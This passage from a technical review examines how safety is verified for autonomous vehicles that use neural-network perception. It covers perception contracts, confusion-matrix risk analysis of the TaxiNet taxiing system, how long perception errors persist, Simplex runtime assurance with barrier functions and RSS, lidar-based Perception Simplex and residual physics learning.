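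- Conformance: in every state and environment within a stated range, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the system is safe whenever every estimate lies in M(x).

A wider set makes conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) studied a lane-keeping car and a robot that follows rows of crops, both in simulation. They used data to find the typical estimate for each true state, then calculated the largest set around it that kept the vehicle safe. This guarantees correctness, but conformance had to be measured. In some conditions over 90% of the network's outputs fell within the set, while in parts of the state space the match was poor.

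In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used the data to set the width and reduced the range of environments until the proof succeeded. Their main example is an aircraft that lands by camera. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a conventional algorithm calculates the aircraft's position from them. The aircraft starts its approach 2.3 kilometres out and has to stay within a corridor that narrows towards the runway.

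They fitted the contract in two steps. Regression gave the centre of M(x), the typical estimate for each true state. A second regression gave a radius large enough to include a chosen share of the sampled estimates. The number of samples follows from a standard inequality. With n independent samples and confidence 1 − δ,

true conformance ≥ measured conformance − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

To keep this gap to 1% with 99.9% confidence takes about 34,500 samples, and the researchers used 40,000.

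A reachability tool then calculated every position the aircraft could reach if all estimates stayed within the contract. Where these positions extended beyond the corridor, the algorithm split the starting positions into smaller groups, removed the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and fitted the contract again. After 12 rounds, it had found a range of lighting conditions for which the correctness proof succeeded. The range excludes some nearly normal daylight, which an engineer might not have expected, because glare hides the points on the runway when the sun is at certain angles. Such a result helps define the operational design domain. Simulations supported the result, as all 30 landings inside the range stayed in the corridor and 8 of the 10 landings outside the range did not.

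However, the theorem requires 100% conformance, and the measured conformance was 92.4%. Conformance was higher during the 30 simulated landings, where 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates fell within the contract. That leaves an average of about 14 estimates per landing outside the contract, and the proof does not cover a landing with even one. The landings were safe anyway, probably because later estimates corrected the occasional bad one. This is an encouraging test result, but by the rule of three, 30 successful landings support only a claim that fewer than about 10% of landings fail.

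A second example, a racing drone that flies through gates, shows the same gap more clearly. Li and colleagues set a target of only 70% conformance because the drone's perception was very sensitive, and they measured 72.4%. All 20 simulated flights inside the approved range succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside it failed. The contract evidently separated good conditions from bad ones well, even though its central premise was false for more than a quarter of the samples.

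### Replacing the network with its error rates

Instead of requiring that errors never exceed a bound, engineers can measure how often each error occurs and calculate the resulting risk. A confusion matrix contains the necessary counts. Each row is a true state, each column an estimate, and each entry the number of test images with that combination. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built one for TaxiNet's headings from 11,108 images:

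| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

When the aircraft points straight, the network is right in 4,748 of 7,035 cases, or 67.5%, and answers "left" in 30.4%. Such shares form a probabilistic abstraction, which replaces the camera and the network with the probability of each answer for each true state. The analysis then needs only these probabilities, the controller and the motion model. A program called a probabilistic model checker follows all possible sequences and adds up the probabilities of those that break a limit. For 30 steps this took less than a tenth of a second. The network's size does not affect the analysis time, because the size of the matrix depends only on the number of cells.

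The measured shares are uncertain, so the researchers also calculated confidence intervals for the risk. This was much harder, and the program could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

The result also depends on which images go into the matrix. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. This part of their matrices, which use five positions instead of three, shows how the errors differ:

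| True state | Light | Estimated centred, straight | Estimated centred, pointing left | Estimated centred, pointing right | Estimated left of centre, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred, straight | Bright | 964 | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Centred, straight | Dark | 499 | 621 | 14 | 13 |
| Left of centre, straight | Bright | 45 | 39 | 3 | 475 |
| Left of centre, straight | Dark | 203 | 765 | 1 | 125 |

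In the dark, when the aircraft is centred and pointing straight, the network's most frequent output is that it points left. The controller responds by turning right. The aircraft is then right of centre and pointing right, and the same output again would make the controller turn it past 35 degrees. Errors mostly in one direction are more dangerous than the same number split between both directions, which would partly cancel.

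Watson and colleagues calculated the risk over two successive stretches of 20 steps. The aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and the figures are for the worst such start:

| First stretch | Second stretch | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | All images pooled | 30.7% |

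They warn against taking the absolute values too seriously, since the model is coarse. The comparison is more informative. The pooled matrix overstates the risk in bright light about tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half. The pooled matrix might give a reasonable average for a whole fleet. If half of all runs took place entirely in the dark and half in bright light, the average would be 29%. But an operator deciding whether to allow taxiing at night needs the figure for darkness.

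Dividing the analysis into conditions also helps with routes that nobody has tested as a whole. In the same paper, the researchers analysed a simulated model race car with a lidar network one track segment at a time, then combined the segments. From a good starting position, four left turns in a row had a 33.8% risk of failure and four right turns had a 6.9% risk, while straight segments had none. A designer could use this to restrict the car to clockwise tracks until the network improves.

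### Acting on known errors

If engineers know how a network tends to err, the system can allow for those errors while running. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) does this by inverting the perception contract. An ordinary contract gives the possible estimates for a true state, whereas the inverted contract gives the true states that could have produced an estimate. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of these states. For example, if the network estimates a gap of 20 metres to the car ahead, and the true gap could be anywhere from 14 to 22 metres (illustrative figures), the controller behaves as though it were 14.

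The tests covered 54 combinations of three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers in a driving simulator. With perfect perception, all 54 drives were safe. With the real perception networks, the nine drives in clear weather were safe, but the 45 in fog and rain ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average. In each of the other 12, the true state was at some point outside the set the contract allowed for. On test data, the contract included the true state 91.2% of the time.

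The method works only if states can be ranked by danger, so that any action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. This is plausible for following distance, because braking that prevents a collision at a gap of 14 metres also prevents one at 22 metres. It is less obvious for steering, because if the car could be on either side of the lane's centre, a correction that suits one side may be wrong for the other.

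Engineers can also redesign the controller to account for the errors. DeepDECS, an earlier method by some of the TaxiNet researchers, uses the same kind of probabilistic abstraction to construct a controller with a safety guarantee. For TaxiNet in the dark, a suitable controller might wait for a second "pointing left" reading before turning right. As Păsăreanu and colleagues note in their closed-loop study, DeepDECS does not calculate confidence intervals, so its guarantee assumes that the measured error rates are exact.

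A real vehicle needs many assumptions at once, for instance about its detector, its position estimate and its friction estimate, and the doubts about them add up. If each assumption i is false with a probability of at most δᵢ, then all of them are true with a probability of at least

1 − (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …)

This formula does not require the doubts to be independent. Ten contracts with 99.9% confidence each, the level in the landing study, give at least 99% confidence in all ten. With 95% each, the guaranteed figure is 50%. Risk also accumulates over time. Watson and colleagues derived an upper bound of 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ on the risk over k stretches of operation, each with a risk of at most ε. For TaxiNet in continuous bright light, with ε at 1%, the bound reaches 63% after 100 stretches. With light and dark in any order, their ε was 30.6%, and the bound reaches 97% after ten stretches. The true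 risk may be lower, but only the bound could be cited in a safety case.

### Errors that last

Every method so far uses samples to support its claim about the network, and most count each image separately, which ignores how long errors last. Duration matters a great deal for the detector described earlier, which misses 1% of pedestrians per frame. If the frames are independent, the probability that it misses the same person in ten given consecutive frames (one second at ten frames a second) is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰.

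Now let r be the probability that one miss follows another, and m the overall miss rate. In the simplest model with memory, the probability of ten consecutive misses is

m × r⁹

The overall rate is 1% in every row of this table:

| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Average length of a run of misses | Ten consecutive misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent frames) | 1 frame | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50% | 2 frames | 0.002% |
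| 90% | 10 frames | 0.39% |
| 99% | 100 frames | 0.91% |

If errors persist, the result is nearly 1%, about 10¹⁸ times the figure for independent frames. Persistence is the more realistic assumption for many causes of error, because two frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. The low sun or unusual coat that caused the first miss is still there for the second. Random sensor noise is an exception, since it changes with every frame.

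A confusion matrix gives m but not r, because it doesn't record the order of the images. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their closed-loop analysis assumes independent images from an unchanging source. This assumption strongly affects their estimate of the risk of an abort. They added a check on the network's internal values that rejects doubtful images, after which the system takes another picture. The check rejected 17.9% of the test images, and the model aborts after ten rejections in a row. For independent images, the probability of that is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, and the researchers describe the risk as very small. But a slowly taxiing aircraft photographs nearly the same scene each time. If one rejection followed another 90% of the time, the probability would be 0.179 × 0.9⁹, or about 7%.

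Aborting is at least safe, but the same assumption also affects the calculated risk of leaving the taxiway. It could make that risk look lower than it is, especially when the errors all push the aircraft the same way. A controller that waits for a second estimate, like the hypothetical one for darkness above, gains little if that estimate repeats the first.

Using separate matrices for bright and dark images is a partial remedy. Lighting is one reason errors persist from one step to the next, and a model that keeps the scene dark for 20 steps accounts for it. With the lighting held constant, successive errors should be closer to independent. This works only for causes that someone has identified and collected images of. A stain on the lens or worn paint along one taxiway would still produce long runs of errors that the model treats as independent.

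Persistence also weakens the sampling formula for contracts. The 34,500 samples must be independent, which Li and colleagues ensured in the landing study by drawing states and lighting at random in a simulator. A developer could collect that many consecutive frames from a real car in less than an hour, but they would come from one or two roads in one kind of weather, so the 1% gap in the formula would mean very little. Recorded drives are still the natural place to measure r, as long as developers count whole runs of errors and collect them from many separate drives.

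### How the loop changes the inputs

In operation, the network's own errors help to determine which images it receives next. The position estimates in the closed-loop TaxiNet study show why this matters:

| True position | Test images | Estimated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% |

Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the network is most accurate at the centre because most of its training images came from aircraft that followed the line. An error that steers the aircraft away from the line therefore takes it to places where further errors are more likely. Some of these errors are harmless. At the far left, the network never placed the aircraft right of the centre, and in 62% of cases it still placed it left of the centre. In the other 38% it placed the aircraft at the centre,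 so the controller had no reason to steer back towards the line if the estimated heading was also straight.

The overall accuracy of 62% is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in use, which depends on how much time the aircraft spends in each position. A probabilistic abstraction accounts for this because it has a separate error rate for each position, and the motion model determines how often the aircraft reaches each one.

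Conformance to a contract has to hold in every state the vehicle can reach, but those states depend on the network's errors. Li and colleagues avoid circular reasoning by starting from a generous estimate of the reachable states and proving a tighter one. The measured conformance rate still depends on where the samples come from. It rose from 92.4% to 98.6% for the landing aircraft and from 72.4% to 93.6% for the drone when they measured it along simulated flights, probably because a working controller keeps the vehicle near its planned path, where perception is better.

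The same correction can also work less well with a different controller. In the driving study by Miao and colleagues, each of the three controllers had 15 unsafe drives before correction. The correction made all 15 safe with the simplest steering method, 12 with the second and only 6 with the third, although the networks, tracks and weather were the same. The researchers do not explain the difference. However, they had fitted the contract to three hours of driving with a safe controller, and another controller may take the car to positions and angles that are rare in those data. If so, a developer who replaces the steering algorithm has to collect new perception data, even though the network has not changed.

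## Can a simple verified component keep an opaque one safe?

A monitor can block TaxiNet's dangerous estimates, but something else must then bring the aircraft to a safe state. The Simplex architecture uses a simple, verified fallback controller for this. An unverified controller drives for as long as the fallback could still take over and keep the vehicle safe. Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described the architecture in 2001, and Crenshaw (2008) describes its aim as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

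A sorting program can guarantee a correct result even if it uses a fast sorter that nobody has proved correct. It checks that the result is in order and still contains every item, and falls back on a slow, proven sorter if the check fails. A car cannot redo a step like this, because it has already moved by the time the check fails, so its monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed.

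### States from which the fallback can recover

A Simplex system has a main controller, a fallback controller and a monitor that switches between them. The main controller may be a neural network. To design the monitor, engineers define two sets of states, where a state is a list of quantities such as distance and speed. Allowed states satisfy the safety requirement at that moment. Recoverable states are those from which the fallback can keep the vehicle in allowed states from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is allowed because it has not hit the wall, but the state is not recoverable because the car cannot stop in time.

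Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle, and the fallback brakes at a constant rate a. At distance d and speed v, the state is recoverable if

d ≥ v²/2a

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 33.3 metres to stop. The fallback can therefore prevent a collision if it starts braking 40 metres from an obstacle, but not if it starts at 30 metres.

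The monitor has to switch slightly before this limit, because the car keeps moving between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the length of a time step. With ten checks a second, the car in the example covers 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch at 35.3 metres or earlier.

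### The safety theorem

The monitor accepts a command from the main controller only when the next state will be recoverable, and otherwise uses the fallback. If the vehicle starts in a recoverable state, this guarantees that it never leaves the allowed states, whatever the main controller outputs.

The proof assumes that the vehicle starts in a recoverable state. If the monitor accepts the command, the next state is also recoverable, because the monitor checked that it would be. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback keeps the next state recoverable. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

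The proof makes no assumption about the main controller. It would hold even if the controller were a network that produced random numbers, so an assessor does not need to know how the network works or what data it was trained on. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers also need not repeat the verification when they change the main controller. This is a large advantage over road testing, where miles driven before a network is retrained may not be valid evidence for the new version.

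The main controller can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system's designers did not need a model of the pilot.

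*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that removes the need to verify the fallback in advance. The monitor always holds a complete plan it has already checked, such as steering a car to the roadside and stopping there. At each step, the fallback proposes a new plan that begins with the main controller's command. The monitor adopts the new plan if it passes a check against a model of the vehicle's motion, and otherwise follows the stored one. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, controlled by neural networks, two aircraft collided without the monitor, while all of them stayed at least 1,500 feet apart with it.

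These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The model of the vehicle's motion is accurate. If the fallback assumes braking of 6 metres per second squared and an icy road allows 2, the recoverable set is wrong.
- The monitor knows the true state.
- The monitor works correctly and on time, and so does the fallback, unless the monitor already holds a checked plan. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller, so a crash of a computer that runs all three parts could defeat it.
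- The vehicle starts in a recoverable state.

Safety alone is also easy to achieve, since a monitor can keep a parked car safe by rejecting every command. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem about when the main controller keeps full control. Each of the main controller's commands must leave the vehicle able to recover, the fallback must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every safe plan. Real fallbacks and monitors rely on approximations and will sometimes miss or reject a safe plan, so some needless interventions are likely.

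### Three kinds of check

Switching at the last moment makes for abrupt driving. A control barrier function replaces the switch with a limit that tightens gradually. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is zero or positive in a set of recoverable states and negative outside it. For a vehicle that moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u the command, the filter permits only commands that satisfy

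∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does, often a constant γ times h. The safety margin h may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the main controller's.

For the car approaching an obstacle, h can be d − v²/2a, the distance that would remain if the car braked fully to a stop. The inequality then requires braking of at least a(1 − γh/v). If γ is 1 per second and the car is still travelling at 20 metres per second, the required braking is 1 metre per second squared at a distance of 50 metres, 4 at 40 metres, and the full 6 at 33.3 metres. A Simplex monitor would let the car hold its speed until close to 33.3 metres and then brake fully.

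Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in their 2017 paper on self-driving cars, checks the gaps between road users. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρa_acc)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car may accelerate at up to a_acc during this time and then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. If the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b_min once its response time has passed.

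Suppose a car and the van ahead both travel at 10 metres per second. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and values of 2, 6 and 8 metres per second squared for a_acc, b_min and b_max (all chosen for illustration), the minimum gap is 9.1 metres, so a car 20 metres behind has more than enough room. But if the van hits a wall and stops instantly, its deceleration exceeds the assumed limit, b_max, and the car would need 15.3 metres. RSS is meant to keep a car from causing collisions, which is a weaker guarantee than keeping it out of all collisions.

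| Method | What the monitor checks | What happens when the check fails | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switching | Whether the fallback could still recover after this command | The fallback takes over | The fallback works from every recoverable state |
| Control barrier function | Whether the command shrinks the safety margin too fast | The filter changes the command as little as possible | The motion model gives the correct rate of change |
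| RSS | Whether the gap is at least the minimum | The car brakes at a required rate | Other road users stay within the assumed limits |

All three methods take the distances and speeds as given. In a car, these numbers often come from a neural network.

### A correct rule with wrong inputs

A stopping calculation shows how much depends on perception. Suppose the car is certain to detect any obstacle at distance D, reacts after a delay L and brakes at rate a. It can stop in time if vL + v²/2a ≤ D, which gives a maximum speed of

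v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

With guaranteed detection at 50 metres, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop in time is about 21.7 metres per second (78 km/h). With detection at 25 metres, it is about 14.6 metres per second (52 km/h). Halving the detection distance lowers that speed by about a third.

Suppose the developer believes that the detector works at 50 metres and sets the speed limit at 21.7 metres per second, but the network recognises a certain overturned lorry only at 25 metres. The car travels 10.8 metres before it starts to brake and hits the lorry at 17.3 metres per second (62 km/h), even though the monitor, the formula and the brakes all worked as specified.

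RSS has the same weakness. If the network estimates the van's speed at 12 metres per second when the true speed is 10, the calculated minimum gap falls from 9.1 metres to 6.3, and the monitor accepts gaps that are too short. If the network fails to detect the van, the monitor cannot check the gap at all.

The safety theorem thus removes the need to trust a network that proposes commands, but a network that supplies the monitor with the positions of objects must still be trusted. The theorem assumes that the monitor receives the true state, which for perception is the same assumption that nobody could prove in the TaxiNet analysis. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines Simplex with contracts between components, but a monitor can enforce a contract only on quantities it can measure reliably.

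### A detector with a geometric guarantee

In *Perception Simplex* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues derive the detection distance from geometry. Their safety layer runs beside Baidu's Apollo, a complete driving system, and looks for obstacles with Depth Clustering, a classical lidar algorithm they had analysed in an earlier paper, *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022).

A rotating lidar has many lasers stacked one above another, so each turn produces columns of points that start on the ground near the car. The algorithm goes up each column and calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next. On a flat road, the slope stays near zero. If it jumps by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks the point as part of an obstacle.

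Suppose two neighbouring beams hit an upright surface. The line from the last ground point to the lower of the two rises at some angle θ, and the line between the two is vertical. The slope therefore jumps by θ and then by 90° − θ. At least one of these jumps must be 45 degrees or more, so the algorithm cannot mistake the surface for road. The beams spread apart with distance, which means that an obstacle farther away has to be taller to catch two of them. For a given sensor, the guarantee takes the form

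y ≥ kx + b

where y is the obstacle's height, x its distance, and k and b are constants that follow from the sensor and the algorithm's settings.

The safety layer compares the obstacles it detects with the main system's list. If one is missing from the list and the car could reach it before stopping, the layer brakes. It does not need to identify what kind of object each obstacle is, so its task can be fully specified, as Salay and Czarnecki recommended.

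Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, and an automatic comparison counted 7,402 of them as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the real object or offset from it, and 10 to one vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, which left no real misses. By the rule of three, 7,565 successes would put the miss rate below 0.04%. But many of the labels show the same vehicle in successive frames, so the number of independent observations is much smaller.

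They also tested the whole design in simulation, with a stationary car in the road that the main system could not detect. For this obstacle and sensor, the formula gave a maximum safe speed of 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h). That speed implies that detection was guaranteed only to about 21 metres, although the lidar had a range of 100 metres. The researchers ran 80 combinations of starting speed and distance ten times each. Below the speed limit, the design did as well as a car that braked from the first moment, which is the best any fallback limited to braking could do. Above the limit, it had more collisions than that car.

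The calculation allowed only 0.01 seconds for delays, but the measured time for lidar detection alone was up to 0.038 seconds. The error hardly matters, because allowing 0.05 seconds would lower the limit only to about 17.4 metres per second. Reaching motorway speeds would require a sensor with more closely spaced beams.

### Obstacles outside the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the obstacle and the air meet certain conditions. The obstacle must be wide enough for the beams to hit it, about 17 centimetres at 75 metres for Waymo's sensor, and its surface must rise at more than 10 degrees. At least one beam must also hit the ground in front of it. For the same sensor, this excludes anything closer than 6.7 metres unless the car has extra short-range sensors. A person lying on the road is much lower than a car, so detection is certain only at a shorter distance.

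The lidar beams must also return to the sensor. Glass, mirrors, very dark surfaces and fog can prevent this. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the sensor's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze, Waymo's 75-metre range would shrink to 7.5 metres, and the stopping formula would allow a speed of about 7 metres per second with the delay and braking from the earlier example. In dense fog, the range would be less than a metre, which is well inside the zone that the guarantee excludes, so the car could not rely on the guarantee at any speed. These limits help define the operational design domain, but the car still needs a reliable way to determine its lidar's current range.

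Moving obstacles are the largest gap. The theorem covers stationary objects and, by extension, those moving away, but not a cyclist who crosses the car's path or an oncoming car that drifts over the centre line. Emergency braking will often help, but nobody has proved that it will be enough. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) extends the geometric guarantee to air taxis, with similar conditions on the size of the obstacle.

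*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) uses a geometric lidar detector differently. Several different neural networks detect objects in parallel, and a Function Monitor excludes any network whose output departs too far from the rest. An Anomaly Monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data. When it finds one, the car switches from the networks to the geometric detector, which fits simple shapes, such as boxes for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians, to groups of lidar points. If the car cannot resolve a problem, a remote operator can take over.

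The researchers have tested both monitors in real vehicles. The design still depends heavily on the Anomaly Monitor, because the geometric detector takes over only after an alarm. If all the networks miss a pedestrian and the monitor finds nothing unusual, the car will not brake. Voting does not help when the networks share a mistake, as research on error consistency suggests they often do. Perception Simplex avoids this dependence on an alarm by running its lidar check all the time, but it then has to handle every false alarm.

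### Letting the two layers exchange information

Perception Simplex ignores lanes, so an obstacle beside the car's path can make the car stop. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) is meant to prevent such needless stops by letting information flow both ways between the learned system and the safety layer.

When the safety layer rejects a proposed action as unsafe, it sends the learned system the reason, such as the position of a missed obstacle. The learned system can then propose another action. If that one passes the check, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the fallback brakes. The safety proof is short because every action the car takes has either passed the check or come from the fallback.

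Information flowing the other way is riskier. Engineers normally keep the outputs of a neural network out of a safety layer, since errors could enter along with them. The researchers model the software as a graph in which arrows show how a fault in one function can cause a fault in another. They then derive which outputs the safety layer may use:

- It may use an output that neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. Their example is lane detection.
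- It may not use an output that feeds the obstacle detector, such as a preprocessed image. One fault could then mislead both the network and the safety layer that checks it.
- They also exclude outputs calculated from the obstacle detector's results, because these would create a loop that their model does not cover.

With lane positions available, the safety layer brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores those farther away. The researchers tested this in the CARLA driving simulator with TransFuser++, an end-to-end network. They made the system behave as if it had missed a stationary obstacle and ran each case ten times:

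| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When the obstacle was near the lane, no system hit it, so Perception Simplex's stops in nine of ten runs were unnecessary. Adding lane information removed most of these stops, but with ten runs, the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The completed runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for the network alone. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, each run ended when the car stopped, so no car with a safety layer could finish.

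TransFuser++ cannot accept external constraints, so the researchers tested the other direction of communication in a second simulator, nuPlan. There, a planner that received the position of the missed obstacle completed 29 of 39 runs, mostly by changing lanes before the car had to brake. Nobody has yet tested both directions in one system.

The guarantee assumes that lane detection is correct. If it fails together with obstacle detection, the safety layer may place a real obstacle in the next lane and merely release the throttle. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to a system failure by itself, f₂ the same for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both faults are present, the failure probability is

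f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

If each value is 50%, for illustration, this is 62.5%, compared with 50% for Perception Simplex and 75% for the network alone. The researchers consider this a minor drawback, since any car with faulty lane detection is already in danger and neither guarantee covers it.

The safety layer relies on the lane output, so its protection depends on how often lane and obstacle detection fail together. The graph treats the two as independent because neither feeds the other, but in TransFuser++ one network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. A dirty lens or low sun could therefore spoil both at once. In the graph, this would be a fault in a shared earlier stage that reaches the safety layer through the lane output, and the definition of independence does not rule out such a path. The tests could not reveal the problem because the researchers assumed correct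 lane detection throughout. A separate lane detector with its own camera would strengthen the safety case.

### When braking is the wrong response

The fallback in Perception Simplex can only brake, and a needless or badly timed stop can cause a collision even when the system's guarantee about stationary obstacles ahead holds. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 6 metres per second squared because its lidar falsely detects an obstacle, and another car follows 20 metres behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first about three seconds after the first began braking, at a relative speed of 9 metres per second.

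In their paper on Perception Simplex, Bansal and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which a deer jumps in front of the car. If the main system fails to detect the deer, the safety layer brakes, which reduces the impact and gives the main system more time. Once the main system detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. They chose this rule because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other vehicles, and the safety layer cannot determine which is worse. Their guarantee therefore covers obstacles that the main system misses, but not bad decisions it makes about obstacles it has detected.

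Some vehicles cannot stop. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site, and that a group of fast fixed-wing aircraft could fly in circles that do not cross until people can intervene. For a car on a motorway, pulling over is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but the car has to locate the hard shoulder and check that it is empty. A more capable fallback therefore needs more perception, and each additional thing it has to perceive needs either its own guarantee or an assumption justified in the safety case.

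### Actions that are safe now but block the mission

A monitor can also accept every command and still let the vehicle fail at its task. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (June 2026), Tsai and Hariri tested this in a simple highway simulator. They gave a vehicle checkpoints to reach, zones to avoid and limited fuel, then inserted faulty commands that made it skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden zone or waste fuel. Such commands need not bring the vehicle close to a collision.

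A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The vehicle completed its mission in about 44% of runs, the same as with no monitor. This is unsurprising, because the monitor had no information about the checkpoints, zones or fuel budget. Tsai and Hariri's own monitor had this information and predicted several steps ahead whether the vehicle would stay safe and could still finish its mission. It raised the success rate to 73%. When it predicted only one step ahead, the success rate was 52%, because it often detected the problem too late.

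In separate runs without faults, the monitor also rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted. In all 30 runs that still failed, the fallback had taken over but could not prevent the failure. Tsai and Hariri classify 24 of the 30 as failures of driving safety, and dense traffic contributed to 21. Their fallback slows down and follows the lane, but they did not prove from which states this is enough. Without that proof, the safety theorem does not apply, however well the monitor predicts.

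The boundary between mission and safety also depends on which variables engineers include in the state. A drone that flies past its last reachable landing site will crash when its battery runs out, even if it is far from any obstacle. A Simplex monitor will accept the command to fly on if the state contains only position and speed. With the remaining charge included, the monitor will detect that the drone is about to leave the recoverable set and make it land.

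## When does placing a network inside a physics model help?

A monitor that checks whether a vehicle can still recover relies on equations of motion, which always leave something out. For a small drone, Newton's laws give the acceleration from rotor thrust and gravity. The prediction is wrong close to the ground, because the ground obstructs the air that the rotors push down, which adds lift. This ground effect varies with height and speed in ways that are hard to calculate. In residual learning, engineers keep the known equations and train a network to predict only what the equations omit.

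### Correcting the equations or replacing them

The combined model has the form

next state = f(state, command) + r(state, command)

where f stands for the known equations and r for the network. The training targets are simple to compute. *Learning on the Fly* (2025), which applies the method to drones, defines the missing part as the measured acceleration minus the acceleration that the equations predict. If the equations predict 1.0 metre per second squared and the drone accelerates at 1.3, the network's target for that moment is 0.3.

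A network could instead learn the whole motion, but it would have to learn the effect of gravity from examples. *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* (2026) notes that learning the dynamics directly can require a lot of data. If a residual network's output is close to zero in unfamiliar conditions, the known equations still describe most of the motion. A network that replaces the equations does not have this fallback. However, ordinary training does not ensure that the residual network's output will be small in those conditions.

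Physics-informed training uses the equations in a weaker way. It adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = error on the data + λ × (violation of the equations)²

The weight λ sets how much a violation counts. *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (2021) calls this a soft constraint and points out that, even with a large training set, it does not guarantee that the network obeys the equations. Training can produce a network that violates them slightly but fits the data better. The penalty may well improve the network, but a safety case cannot assume that the network obeys the equations. In a residual design, the equations are ordinary code that an engineer can inspect, and only r is in doubt.

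### From an error bound to a bound on the motion

Let x be a drone's height error in metres. Suppose that a feedback controller reduces x at a rate proportional to its size, and that e is the part of the missing effect that the network fails to cancel:

x′ = −kx + e, with |e| ≤ E

Whenever x exceeds E/k, the term −kx outweighs e and x shrinks. The same happens in the other direction below −E/k. Solving the equation gives

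|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)| exp(−kt) + (E/k)(1 − exp(−kt))

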